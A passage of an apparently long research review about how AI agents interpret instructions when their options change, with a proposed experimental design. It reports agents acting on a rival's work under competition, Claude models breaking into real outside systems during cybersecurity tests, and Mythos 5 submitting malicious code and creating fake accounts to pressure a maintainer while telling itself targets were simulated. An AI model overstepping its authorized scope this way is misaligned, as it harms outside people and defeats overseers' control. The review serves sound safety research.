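| Own score | Listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own score | Listed, with its effect | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Comparison | Listed | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Comparison | Listed, with its effect | 18 | 52 | 48 |

No agent acted on the other's release unless the list included that action, although every run provided the tool for it. Even with the action listed, all three models left the other release alone when their rewards depended on their own scores and the effect wasn't stated. Competition and a stated effect together had far more influence than either did separately. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, acted on the other release in 20 runs with competition alone, in 3 with the stated effect alone, and in all 52 with both.

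GLM-5 returned no text in about a third of its calls in two of the unlisted conditions, so some of its zeros may reflect missing responses rather than a choice not to act. In an earlier experiment with a queue of security incidents, it took the action in one of the ten runs that didn't list it. Listing the action raised the rate there too, but isn't strictly necessary. The agent that started behind never finished its own release in any run, so it is unknown whether a real model, as opposed to a perfect player, had a good legitimate alternative.

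Of the three studies, this one is the most relevant to option change, because an existing option becomes noticeable. The agents could have acted on the other release all along, but did so only when someone pointed it out. An agent might also take a listed action as one that somebody approved, much as survey respondents look for meaning in the answers a researcher offers. The agents' written reasoning gives little sign of this. In 88% of the crossings that Kanchi examined in the software-release setting, the agent referred to the reward formula or to its standing against the other agent. Because the written assignments never changed, the experiment shows agents departing from a clear scope under temptation, but doesn't test whether they can interpret an instruction whose meaning has become uncertain.

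Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, didn't cross the line in any of 100 runs, but at least 20 of those runs didn't list the action and so did little to prompt it. The fairest comparison is the incident queue with the action listed and its effect stated, where Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 each crossed the line in nine of ten runs and the newer models each did so in none of ten. Zero in ten runs is still compatible with a true rate as high as 26%. Opus 5.5 may also have behaved better because it suspected a test.

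About 88% of these two models' explanations for declining mentioned harm or unfairness to the other agent, and only about 28% mentioned whose job it was. A model that stays within its scope mainly to avoid harm might still delete Emily's promotional emails.

### Exercises that reached the real internet

In July 2026 Anthropic searched the records of its cybersecurity tests and found that Claude models had entered the real systems of outside organisations. A later search found another case, bringing the total to four incidents, in seven runs involving four models. In each test, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional company's computers. The prompts said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave it access. None of the prompts stated which systems were in scope.

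Nobody planned this option change. The people who wrote the prompts expected the options to be limited to a sealed set of practice machines, all of them permitted targets, so they had no more reason to exclude outside systems than the traveller had to rule out flights with two stops. At execution, however, the options included much of the internet.

Three of the incidents match kinds of change described earlier. Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company and found a real one with almost the same name, so a new option fitted the instruction's wording. An internal research model lost its target when the practice machine shut down on schedule after 24 hours, and it looked for substitutes. Claude Mythos 5 still had its target but pursued it through real public services that the designers thought it couldn't reach, which affected outside organisations.

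In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but the command didn't work, so, like the robots, it had no working option to do nothing. It tried seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into a system unrelated to the exercise.

The false statement about internet access made things worse. A model that reads that it has no internet access and then finds a working connection can conclude either that the statement is wrong, in which case the exercise has broken down and the model should stop, or that the statement is right and the apparent internet is part of the simulation. Mythos 5 and the research model both concluded that the internet was simulated.

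### Misreading or disregard

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the break-ins to the models' false belief that everything within reach was in scope, and describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic partly withdrew this explanation because it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. The company also blamed recklessness and what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue with the task.

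Correcting a model should change its behavior if it had misread the situation, but not if its reading was already right. To test the models on this basis, Anthropic's researchers went back to critical points in the records, edited what the model had just seen, and let it continue many times. The table shows how often Opus 4.7 went on to interact with the real company's system.

| What the researchers added | Share of continuations |
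|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| Evidence that the company was real | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, because Opus 4.7 had already noticed that it was. When asked directly, it said the company was real 89% of the time. It also said 75% of the time that it had authorization, apparently because it could reach the company from the exercise network and the names matched. Under the notice, nearly all the remaining activity was only reading. Opus 4.7 seems to have understood its situation but misread its instruction, which is easier to correct than misunderstanding the situation.

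It was still a careless mistake. The model questioned its authorization in only 1.5% of repeated runs. When the researchers asked who had authorized it, the model answered every time that nobody had. It also estimated, on average, a 25% chance that the company had nothing to do with the exercise, which should have been enough to make it stop and check.

Mythos 5 responded differently. Evidence that the internet was real, added just before the model committed to the harmful plan, raised the share of continuations in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead in about 45% of continuations, the same as without the evidence. Only a flat statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from carrying out the original plan, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of cases.

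That last result counts against the explanation that the model simply didn't care whether its target was real, because it would then have had no reason to stop or to look for a simulated one. Simple misreading doesn't fit the evidence either, because the model could interpret the outputs correctly when it wasn't working on the task. When fresh copies of Mythos 5 saw the outputs from the run one at a time, they judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly treated its evidence that way in only 1% of its steps.

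Its answers to questions were similarly unstable. It acknowledged a possible effect on real systems in up to 88% of answers soon after committing to the plan, but in about 15% once it had taken a few hundred steps. It acknowledged possible harm about twice as often when told that its operators wouldn't read the answer (27% against 13%). In one exchange, it put the chance of a real target at 5%, then lowered the figure to 2% or less when the researchers asked why it was carrying on.

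Mythos 5 is therefore best described as having persuaded itself of a misreading. From outside, this looks the same as an ordinary misreading or disregard for the instruction. Tools that examine a model's internal activity showed weak signs of unexpressed doubts in Mythos 5, but Anthropic regards these as inconclusive. The comparison also rests on one run of Mythos 5 and one closely studied run of Opus 4.7, in different exercises. The researchers restarted the models partway through, so some of the later behaviour may have followed from earlier steps in the record.

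The research model's behaviour depended heavily on whether it was told it could quit. During the incident, it recognised a real company and stopped. When the researchers repeated that moment, it stopped within ten steps in only 5.5% of cases, so the original outcome was partly luck. When they told it that it could end a broken exercise without penalty, it gave up every time within four turns of losing its target.

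Anthropic's July report suggested that a clear statement of scope would probably have prevented the incidents. Later experiments partly support this. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope, it stopped at once in 90% of cases if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three turns since the reminder. Without a reminder, it never stopped. The reminders all came after the model had begun to go wrong, so the experiments don't show what a limit in the original prompt would have done.

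In other tests, the scope was clear from the start. Anthropic built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, and its successors, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. But an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and in every harmful run the model correctly regarded at least part of the situation as fake.

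Training may have encouraged that assumption. Much of a Claude model's training takes place in simulations, so a model that concludes it is in one is usually correct. Anthropic suspects that this makes its models lean towards that conclusion when unsure. If so, training again lacked the cases that would have distinguished "be careful unless this is a simulation" from "assume this is a simulation", since both rules lead to the same behaviour until a model has access to the real internet. In Mythos 5's final training, Anthropic also left out some exercises in which the task was impossible and only giving up earned a reward. It now considers this a mistake.

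### The UK replays

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, had its own incident in July. AISI deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off, according to its *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) reports that, in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, but that no real-world harm resulted.

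The models' options changed less than in Anthropic's exercises, since the testers had provided the internet on purpose. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that nobody had told the models to avoid the internet. That permission didn't cover deceiving a stranger, though it presumably covered looking things up. The uncertainty was about which uses of a known option the instruction authorized.

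In October, the institute published the results of replaying the scenario in simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

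The model attacked people it could identify as real, which looks more like disregard than misreading. But a model's answer to a direct question may not reflect what influenced it while it was working, and in Anthropic's experiment a flat statement that the system was real ended the original plan. Anthropic inserted that statement immediately before the decision, though, and the experiment with reminders suggests that timing matters. The UK results concern how the model interpreted its targets and provide little evidence about how it applies an instruction to new options.

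Anthropic is cautious about its simulated tests, because a model that calls its surroundings fake in such a test is correct. But Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model says it is in one. Their position seems stronger for Mythos 5, which also called its surroundings a simulation when it was on the real internet.

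XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of the test. Anthropic's simulated exercises don't settle the question. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm in them only after stating that the situation was a simulation, so suspecting a test doesn't always make a model behave better.

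## Ways to make an instruction survive a change of options

In Anthropic's replays, a reminder of scope stopped Mythos 5 most reliably when it came immediately before the model's next step. But whoever writes the reminder has to know which limit is about to matter, and people often don't know that when the options change. Researchers have therefore looked for remedies that don't require predicting the new options, though each requires something else, such as a record of the original situation or some of the user's time.

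### Describing what matters

The traveller could have said "I hate changing planes" instead of "book the morning flight". Both lead to the $210 nonstop on the first trip, but only the description would have helped someone who hates connections on the next trip. Sumers and colleagues used their mushroom problem to work out when a speaker should describe a preference and when to name an action.

A mushroom's value is the sum of a value for its colour and one for its texture. Green is worth 2, red 0 and blue −2, while spots are worth 1, a plain cap 0 and stripes −1. As before, a literal listener picks at random if the mushroom named in an instruction is missing. One who hears "green is worth 2" nearly always picks a green mushroom if there is one. If the listener will make $H$ choices, the first of them in the patch the speaker can see, the value of an utterance $u$ is

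$$U(u) = \frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{present}}(u) + \left(1 - \frac{1}{H}\right) U_{\text{future}}(u)$$

$U_{\text{present}}$ is the average reward in the visible patch, and $U_{\text{future}}$ is the average over all 84 possible patches. Suppose the visible patch contains a spotted red mushroom, a plain red one and a spotted blue one. The formula then gives these average rewards per choice.

| What the speaker says | One choice | Two choices | Four choices |
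|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| "Blue is worth −2" | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| "Green is worth 2" | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.96 |

"Green is worth 2" is useless in the first patch, where nothing is green, but it is the best of the three for a listener who will make four choices.

People tend to switch from instructions to descriptions when the listener will also face unknown options. Sumers and colleagues had 99 participants act as guides, each advising 28 tourists. Each tourist would visit the patch on the screen and then zero, one or three unknown patches. The guides chose an instruction or a description from menus. They favoured instructions for tourists with only one patch to visit and descriptions for the others.

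The researchers then calculated how much each utterance would earn a listener across all 84 patches, where random picking earns 0 and perfect picking earns 1.75. A literal listener earned 0.79. A pragmatic listener, which inferred both the values that would lead a guide to choose those words and how many choices the guide was planning for, earned 0.94. Listeners that assumed a fixed number of choices earned less than this, with 0.83 for one choice and 0.91 for four.

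Pragmatic reasoning raised average earnings from instructions by 0.42 but lowered average earnings from descriptions by 0.07. The loss arose because the model assumed that guides would exaggerate whenever that would earn tourists more, so "spots are worth 1" might mean 2. The guides nearly always told the truth. A listener that reasoned pragmatically about instructions and took descriptions at face value would have earned about 0.98.

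These guides had an advantage over most people because the researchers had taught them what each feature was worth and let them look it up, whereas few travellers could put a price on a connection. The guides also knew when a tourist would be choosing alone. The patches changed, but every mushroom came from the same nine kinds. "Green is worth 2" gives no guidance about a yellow mushroom. A guide can use language to warn of a poisonous kind that isn't in sight, as Sumers and colleagues point out, but must think of it first.

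### Reading a goal in the setting it was written for

The listener can at least recognise when the speaker hasn't thought of the new option. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues developed this idea in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) for robots that follow a written reward function. In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She thinks only of dirt and grass when she writes the reward function, and the robot later comes across lava.

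A robot that takes her function literally may drive straight through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the function instead as evidence of what Alice wants, to be read in light of the map she wrote it for. The robot first works out how it would behave on that map if it followed her function. Let $\tilde\phi$ stand for the average features of that behaviour, such as the number of steps on dirt and on grass. For any set of weights $w$ that might be Alice's true reward function, the chance that she would have written the function $\tilde w$ is

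$$P(\tilde w \mid w, \text{map}) \propto e^{\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi}$$

In words, Alice probably wrote a function that leads to good results by her true standards on the map she was thinking of. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about $w$. (To turn the scores into probabilities, it also has to consider the other functions she might have written. An exact calculation is usually impractical, so the researchers approximate it.)

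Alice's map has no lava, so the weight her function gives lava doesn't affect how well the function performs there. Even a weight of 0 therefore doesn't change what the robot believes about lava.

Uncertainty alone won't keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose it thinks a square of lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10, and can either cross one such square or take a detour that costs 4. The average value of lava is 0, so a robot that maximizes its expected reward will cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route $\xi$ whose worst case is best:

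$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\, \min_{w}\; w \cdot \phi(\xi)$$

The worst case is −10 for crossing and −4 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour.

The researchers tested this in simulated grids. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the test maps. The robot had a sensor for each type of terrain, including lava, in the easiest versions, and only 50 raw measurements of each square in the harder ones. In both cases it ended up in lava less often than a robot that took the reward function literally. The method performed worst when Alice's function relied on a classifier that recognised only dirt, grass and the target, because the classifier could label a lava square as the target before the robot evaluated it.

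One version resembles the problem of the morning nonstop. The robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The cautious robot went to a square that both sensors identified as the target. A cautious assistant would likewise book a morning nonstop if it could. The traveller's next trip has no morning nonstop, so the assistant has to compare worst cases. The morning flight could leave the traveller $200 worse off than the alternative, and the afternoon nonstop $100 worse off, so the assistant would book the afternoon nonstop. It would do this even if the traveller's wording made a preference for mornings 75% likely, although the morning flight would then be better on average.

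The main drawback of this caution is that the robot also avoids good surprises, so it would go round a pot of gold for the same reason it goes round lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a simulated designer, so they didn't test whether the reward functions people write fit the model. They considered only rewards that are weighted sums of features.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the method by having designers write a separate reward function for each environment. The robot combines them as separate pieces of evidence. This made the designers' work easier and improved the robot's performance, but it helps only with environments that somebody thought to include.

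Another follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), states that the method assumes the robot knows both the training environment and the set of functions the designer chose from. A robot that is wrong about either can make the same mistake as the one that misjudged the peanut shopper. If it wrongly believes Alice's map included lava, it will treat her weight of 0 as deliberate. As with the traveller's flights, assuming she considered too little is the safer error, since it only makes the robot more cautious.

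Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the robot would eventually use its uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) already describes such questions as part of the procedure.

### Asking when several options remain

Asking the traveller about the new list has an advantage over any method of inference, because the answer is a new instruction, made with the question's options in view. The difficulty is to ask when it matters without asking all the time.

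*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that hears "place the bowl in the microwave" and finds a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The paper's system, KnowNo, has a language model propose four next steps. It adds a fifth choice, "an option not listed here", and the model gives each choice a confidence score. The robot discards every choice that scores below a threshold. If one is left, it acts, and if several are left, it asks a person to choose. With a threshold of 0.2, for example, scores of 0.55 for the plastic bowl and 0.30 for the metal one would both pass, so the robot would ask.

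A method called *conformal prediction* sets the threshold. The researchers collect a few hundred scenarios in which they know the right answer, and set the threshold low enough for that answer to pass in a chosen share of them, such as 85%. If new scenarios come from the same source, the right answer will pass in at least about the same share. This works even if the language model's confidence is unreliable, because a worse model leads to more questions. In a kitchen test with an 85% target, the robot's usual model, PaLM-2L, needed help in 67% of cases. An older model, GPT-3.5, also met the target but needed help in 86%.

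In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to preferences it had only partly been told. It completed 38% of trials without help and 74% with KnowNo, close to the target of 75%. But with KnowNo it asked for help in 58% of steps and 92% of trials. A simpler rule that reached the same planning accuracy asked in every trial. KnowNo's guarantee assumes that people always answer correctly, but someone who is asked this often may stop reading the questions carefully.

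The guarantee also assumes that the options a robot meets in use resemble those in the calibration scenarios, and it no longer applies if they have changed in kind. Even when it applies, it is only an average. If 10% of scenarios contain a new kind of option and the robot gets all of them wrong, it can still meet an 85% target by doing well on the rest.

A language model may also be confident for the wrong reason. On the traveller's next trip, exactly one flight leaves in the morning, so a model that checks the flights against the instruction's wording has no reason to ask. It would need to consider the traveller's possible goals instead. The table uses the values from the first section to show how much the traveller loses on average if the assistant makes the best booking it can without asking.

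| Probability that the traveller wants mornings | Best booking without asking | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Afternoon nonstop | $50 |
| 67% | Either | $67 |
| 95% | Morning, two stops | $10 |

The assistant should send the traveller a question when the loss in the last column is greater than the trouble of answering. At 50% or 67%, a short message is clearly worth sending, while at 95% it depends on how much the traveller minds the interruption. This rule leads to fewer questions than asking about every change in the list, but the assistant can apply it only if it has thought of both goals.

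How the assistant asks also matters. KnowNo keeps the list of choices short, which saves the user some reading, but the user sees only the choices the model considers likely. If an assistant offered the traveller two morning flights and left out the afternoon nonstop, the traveller's answer would have the same fault as the original instruction, because its meaning would depend on the options shown.

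### Asking about one feature

A question about a single feature can be easier to answer than a choice between whole options, if the assistant knows which feature to ask about. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical household robot that learned to fetch ceramic and metal mugs in a factory. Its owner asks for a glass one, and the robot crashes. The owner can't easily tell whether the glass, the coffee table or the mug's position caused the crash. In a pilot study, none of the five participants identified the relevant features better than chance.

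In the researchers' method, the owner demonstrates the task once. A program then searches for the smallest change to the scene that would make the robot act as the owner did. In this case, it finds that the robot would have succeeded with a ceramic mug. It shows the owner this version and asks whether the material should matter. If the owner says no, the program makes copies of the demonstration with mugs of other materials and retrains the robot on them. If the owner considers the glass object a cup and wanted only mugs, the robot should keep treating the two materials differently.

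Twenty people tried this in three simulated settings, giving 240 responses. They identified the changed feature significantly more often when they could compare the failure with an edited version that succeeded. When the feature mattered for the task, they recognised this 79% of the time. In the other 21%, the robot would have learned to ignore something its user cared about.

The method needs a list of features that might have changed and a program that can edit them in an image. It also starts only after the robot has failed, which is too late if the assistant has already bought a nonrefundable ticket. A flight assistant could do better because its data already list each flight's features. It could compare the old page with the new one and ask before booking, "The morning flight now has two stops. Does that matter?" The answer would help show whether the user cares more about leaving early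 or avoiding connections.

An assistant could also ask for reasons at the start. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) had people compare pairs of mushrooms and say which features had decided their choice. Their system treated any feature a person didn't mention as irrelevant, and used this to create extra training examples. If somebody preferred one mushroom for its colour and shape, for instance, the system swapped the two mushrooms' weights and kept the same preference. It learned people's reward functions from fewer comparisons than a system that was given only their preferences, especially when few features mattered.

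This assumption is risky when the options may change, because people also leave out standards that every option in view already meets. The researchers partly guard against this by swapping only values that appear in the pair. If both flights are nonstop, for example, their system would never create a two-stop flight and assume that the person would accept it.

The extra questions also made the task harder for some participants. The study tested three kinds of question, each on a different group of people. People who compared every feature separately found the task harder and took longer than those who only picked a mushroom. Those who also described the important features in words did not report significantly more difficulty or take significantly longer than those who only picked. That is surprising, because they had to compare every feature as well. With only 12 of the 36 participants in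 each group, the study could easily have missed a real increase in difficulty or time.

### Learning from what people did before

An assistant can avoid some questions by looking at how the user has behaved before. *Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with household tasks in a simulator. An instruction such as "prepare an apple" doesn't settle whether to wash the apple, cut it or put it in the fridge, and people differ on this. The researchers defined 290 such preferences. A model saw three recordings of a user doing tasks and had to name the preference that applied to a new instruction. The recordings also showed other habits, so the model had to work out which one was relevant.

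The 2026 version of the paper reports results for recent models, and the table gives the percentage of preferences that two of them named correctly. GPT-5.5 read exact written logs of the user's actions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had to watch video, so the columns don't show which model reasons better.

| Evidence about the user | GPT-5.5: handling and placement | GPT-5.5: order of tasks | Gemini: handling and placement | Gemini: order of tasks |
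|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 | 18.7 | 31.9 | 14.3 |
| Three recordings from other rooms | 92.5 | 78.0 | 63.3 | 52.1 |
| Three recordings from the same room | 95.0 | 86.9 | 65.9 | 68.2 |

Without any evidence, GPT-5.5 could often predict where people put things, since most people keep milk in the fridge, for example. It could rarely predict the order in which someone liked to do their chores. So past behaviour is most useful for learning preferences that can't be predicted from common sense.

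The last two rows are closer to a test of changed options, because the room and its objects are different but the user's preference is the same. Accuracy fell for both models, and Gemini's fell most on the order of tasks. Xu and colleagues think that models working from video partly associate a habit with the room shown in the video.

Putting the preference into words before acting helped. The researchers measured how many steps they would have to add, remove or replace to turn a model's plan into the user's. For GPT-5.5, the average was 14.0 when it planned directly from the recordings, 7.5 when it first wrote down the preference, and 5.0 when the researchers told it the preference. A written rule such as "wash fruit before eating" leaves out the details of the room. The user can also check it, since a traveller can correct "prefers morning flights" more easily than a set of numbers inside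 a program.

In this study, the researchers always supplied recordings that showed the relevant preference. A real assistant would have to find such recordings among everything else it knew about the user, and sometimes none would exist. If the assistant wrote down a rule after the traveller's one booking, it would be recording a guess as if it were a known preference.

### What developers tell their models

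Developers can also give a model general rules for reading instructions. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, with "faithfulness to human intent" as the foundation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection called "consider context carefully" explains how a model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to judge what people want. The revision also updates the chain of command, which determines whose instructions apply when they conflict. Users direct the model's work within limits that developers and OpenAI set.

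A rule like this helps in some cases where the speaker never considered the option. For example, a model that serves the speaker's intent won't teach the children in Wittgenstein's example to gamble with dice, while one that follows only the words may.

The two-stop morning flight is harder, because the assistant can't tell from the rule which preference the traveller has. The rule still helps somewhat, since an assistant that knows it is looking for a preference has a reason to ask, whereas one that follows the literal wording will just book.

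In other cases the intent may not exist yet. Suppose the assistant finds a $60 fare with a night in an airport. The traveller may never have considered whether saving $70 is worth a bad night's sleep. Xu and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people often construct their preferences as they choose. If so, the assistant may have no intent to infer, and if it claimed to be serving the traveller's intent, it would be making the decision itself. Asking would still help, because it would give the traveller a chance to decide.

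The rule can also give a model too much discretion. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, usually claimed an authorization that, by its own account, nobody had given it. A model inclined to finish its task could describe many unwanted actions as what the user would have wanted. The Spec's warning against privately deciding what a person wants addresses this danger, as does its advice to check before taking a new opportunity.

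It is too early to tell how well such rules work. *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays a Reuters report that OpenAI's current models don't yet fully reflect the revised Spec and that the company is exploring new ways to train them on its principles. Mowshowitz objects that in many of the new examples several considerations all favour the same response, so the examples don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The dice game example has the same weakness, because the speaker's purpose, ordinary manners and concern for the children all rule out the game. The two-stop flight would be a better example because the considerations conflict, and the right response depends partly on whether the assistant can reach the traveller before the fare goes up.

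## Tests that keep the instruction and change the options

Published studies haven't tested how well agents handle the two-stop morning flight, though an experiment could. Zhao and colleagues kept the robot's scene fixed and changed the instruction. The authorization benchmarks test whether agents overstep under pressure, and the tests of trained game-players separated goals that nobody had stated. To isolate the effect of changing the options, researchers would have to keep the instruction word for word and vary what the agent can choose from.

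The design below is a proposal with no results yet, and the numbers in its examples are invented. Findings credited to a named study are published, and most concern things that could spoil such a test.

### The proposed design

In a shopping task, for example, a participant sees the kettles on the left of the table and writes "get the steel one". The assistant later finds the kettles on the right.

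| Options in view | Options at execution |
|---|---|
| Steel, 1.7 litres, $45 | Steel, 0.8 litres, $40 |
| Plastic, 1.0 litre, $25 | Glass, 1.7 litres, $45 |
| Plastic, 0.8 litres, $20 | Plastic, 1.0 litre, $25 |

The steel kettle used to be the biggest as well, so the instruction doesn't show whether the participant wanted steel or a large kettle.

**In step 1, people write instructions.** Each participant chooses something from a list and writes an instruction telling an assistant to get it. The researchers save the list as the participant saw it. They don't mention that the options may change, because the experiments with curtains showed that people word their requests more carefully when they know something is hidden from them. The researchers then ask which features mattered and what the assistant should do if it can't find them, and the participant writes a fuller version, such as "Get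 the steel one. I need at least 1.5 litres, and I don't care what it's made of." Participants write both versions before seeing any other list, so that the fuller version can't simply name the right answer.

In **step 2**, an agent carries out either the brief or the full instruction, with either the original list or a changed one. Nothing else in the prompt should differ between conditions. Kanchi set a good standard by checking that the prompts matched byte for byte outside the paragraph under study.

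In step 3, the writers look at the changed list and say what they would have wanted the assistant to do. They can pick one kettle, accept several, or answer "buy nothing" or "ask me first". They do this before learning what the assistant chose, so that its choice can't influence them. They also choose again from the original list, and the researchers should analyse separately any trials in which a writer has changed their mind.

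Some people who write the same instruction will want different things. Suppose 20 people write "get the steel one", and on seeing the changed list 12 want the glass kettle and 8 want the small steel one. An agent that has only the words and the lists can't tell these people apart. Unless it asks, the best it can do is buy glass for everyone, which is wrong 40% of the time. The researchers can estimate this limit for less common wordings by having other people read the instructions and guess what the writers wanted.

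Some writers may also change their answers. If a person wants the glass kettle today and the steel one next week, but still chooses the same kettle from the original list, they probably had no settled preference about the new options. The researchers could ask some writers twice to see how common this is.

### What to vary

The changed lists should cover the five kinds of change described earlier: a rival that also fits the words, a missing target, features that no longer occur together, a new comparison class, and an option that becomes noticeable. They should also include a change that should not affect the choice, such as swapping one unwanted plastic kettle for another. Some of the lists with a missing target should contain no acceptable option. Anthropic admits that before its incidents it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality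 and had no intended solution in scope.

Half the agents should also see the original list. An agent can work out from it that the steel kettle was the largest and that size may have been the reason for the choice. If agents make fewer mistakes with the original list, recording what users saw is worthwhile. If they make just as many, they either can't use the list or gain nothing from it, and the human readers' results would help show which.

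Finally, a test can vary whether the agent may ask the user questions. Zhang and colleagues built a simulated user who answers only when the agent makes contact, and who clarifies the task without authorizing anything new. Agents that consulted this user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. But the agents chose whether to ask, so the ones that did may have been more careful anyway. Randomly assigning which agents may ask would show how much the permission helps.

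There are seven kinds of list, including the unchanged one. Each can appear with either of two wordings, with or without the original list, and with or without permission to ask, which makes 56 conditions. A smaller study could test only one or two kinds of change.

### Wrong choices and needless questions

An agent makes a *wrong choice* if it does something the writer didn't accept in step 3. Buying any kettle is wrong if the writer wanted the agent to buy nothing, and so is giving up if the writer would have accepted one. If the agent asks a question first, only its final action counts here, and the researchers score the question separately.

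The rule for when to ask about flights applies here too. If the trouble of answering a question costs the writer $2 and a wrong kettle costs $10, asking is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake is above 20%. The researchers can estimate that chance from how often human readers with the same information guess wrong. A question is *needless* if they guess wrong 20% of the time or less. It is *justified* if they guess wrong more often than that and the question lets the writer name the option they want, so "steel or plastic?" wouldn't count.

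An agent that always asked would make very few wrong choices and many needless requests. The researchers should therefore report both rates, along with how often an agent failed to ask when a question was justified.

### The extra error from option change

Let $E$ be the share of trials with a wrong choice. The extra error caused by option change is the rise in errors with brief instructions minus the rise with full ones:

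$$\Delta = (E_{\text{brief, changed}} - E_{\text{brief, same}}) - (E_{\text{full, changed}} - E_{\text{full, same}})$$

Here is an example with invented results for agents that couldn't ask.

| Instruction | Same options | Changed options | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 4% | 31% | 27 points |
| Fully specified | 3% | 9% | 6 points |

The effect is 27 − 6 = 21 points. Subtracting the 6 points removes errors unrelated to the brief wording, such as those caused by confusing descriptions of the new products. Some of those 6 points may come from full instructions that still left something out, in which case 21 is an underestimate.

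Only part of the 31% error rate is due to the agent. If human readers were wrong 18% of the time with the same brief instructions and changed lists, the agent's error rate was 13 points higher than theirs.

The number of trials depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. To distinguish error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ with a 5% two-sided test and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists), the usual approximation for the number of trials in each condition is

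$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

For 20% and 30%, this gives 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 290. With 290 trials in each of the four conditions in the table, the 95% confidence interval for the 21-point effect would run from about 14 to 28 points. An effect of only 10 points would take more trials to establish because it depends on four uncertain rates instead of two. If three of the rates were 20% and the fourth 30%, the researchers would need about 540 trials per condition.

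These have to be independent trials, and running the kettle task 290 times wouldn't provide them. Kanchi notes that at temperature 0, a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's output, repeated runs of the same case hardly vary. Even at higher settings, repeats add less information than new cases. With $m$ runs of each case and a correlation of $\rho$ between runs of the same case, $N$ runs are worth only

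$$\frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Ten runs of 29 cases with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 53 trials. It would be better to collect 290 instructions from different people. (Using the same instructions in every condition would call for a paired analysis, which usually needs fewer trials.)

Testing all 56 conditions would take 16,240 runs but only 1,740 answers from 290 writers about the changed lists, because a writer's answer about one changed list can be used in all eight conditions with that list.

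### A file clean-up and a robot scene

In a file clean-up test, the participant sees a folder with three drafts of a March report and the final version, and writes "delete the drafts". Before the agent starts, a colleague's folder syncs into this one and adds the only copy of an unfinished contract, called "Contract draft". Four files now match the instruction, but it didn't specify a number, so the agent can't tell from the count that anything has changed. The full instruction might be "delete drafts 1 to 3 of the March report, since the final version replaces them". In the harmless version of the change, the colleague's folder contains only photographs.

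The researchers can score this task by comparing the folder before and after the run instead of relying on the agent's report of what it deleted. Zhang and colleagues do this for file tasks. A mistake costs more here than in the kettle task. If losing the contract would cost the writer $100 and a question still costs $2, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 2%.

In the robot scene, a table holds one large red cup and two small blue ones, and the participant says "bring me the big cup". Someone then adds an even larger green cup full of paintbrushes. The words now fit the green cup best, but most people would presumably still want the red one, so the target has to be identified from the writer's answer. In Zhao and colleagues' scenes, the right object is always the one that fits the words.

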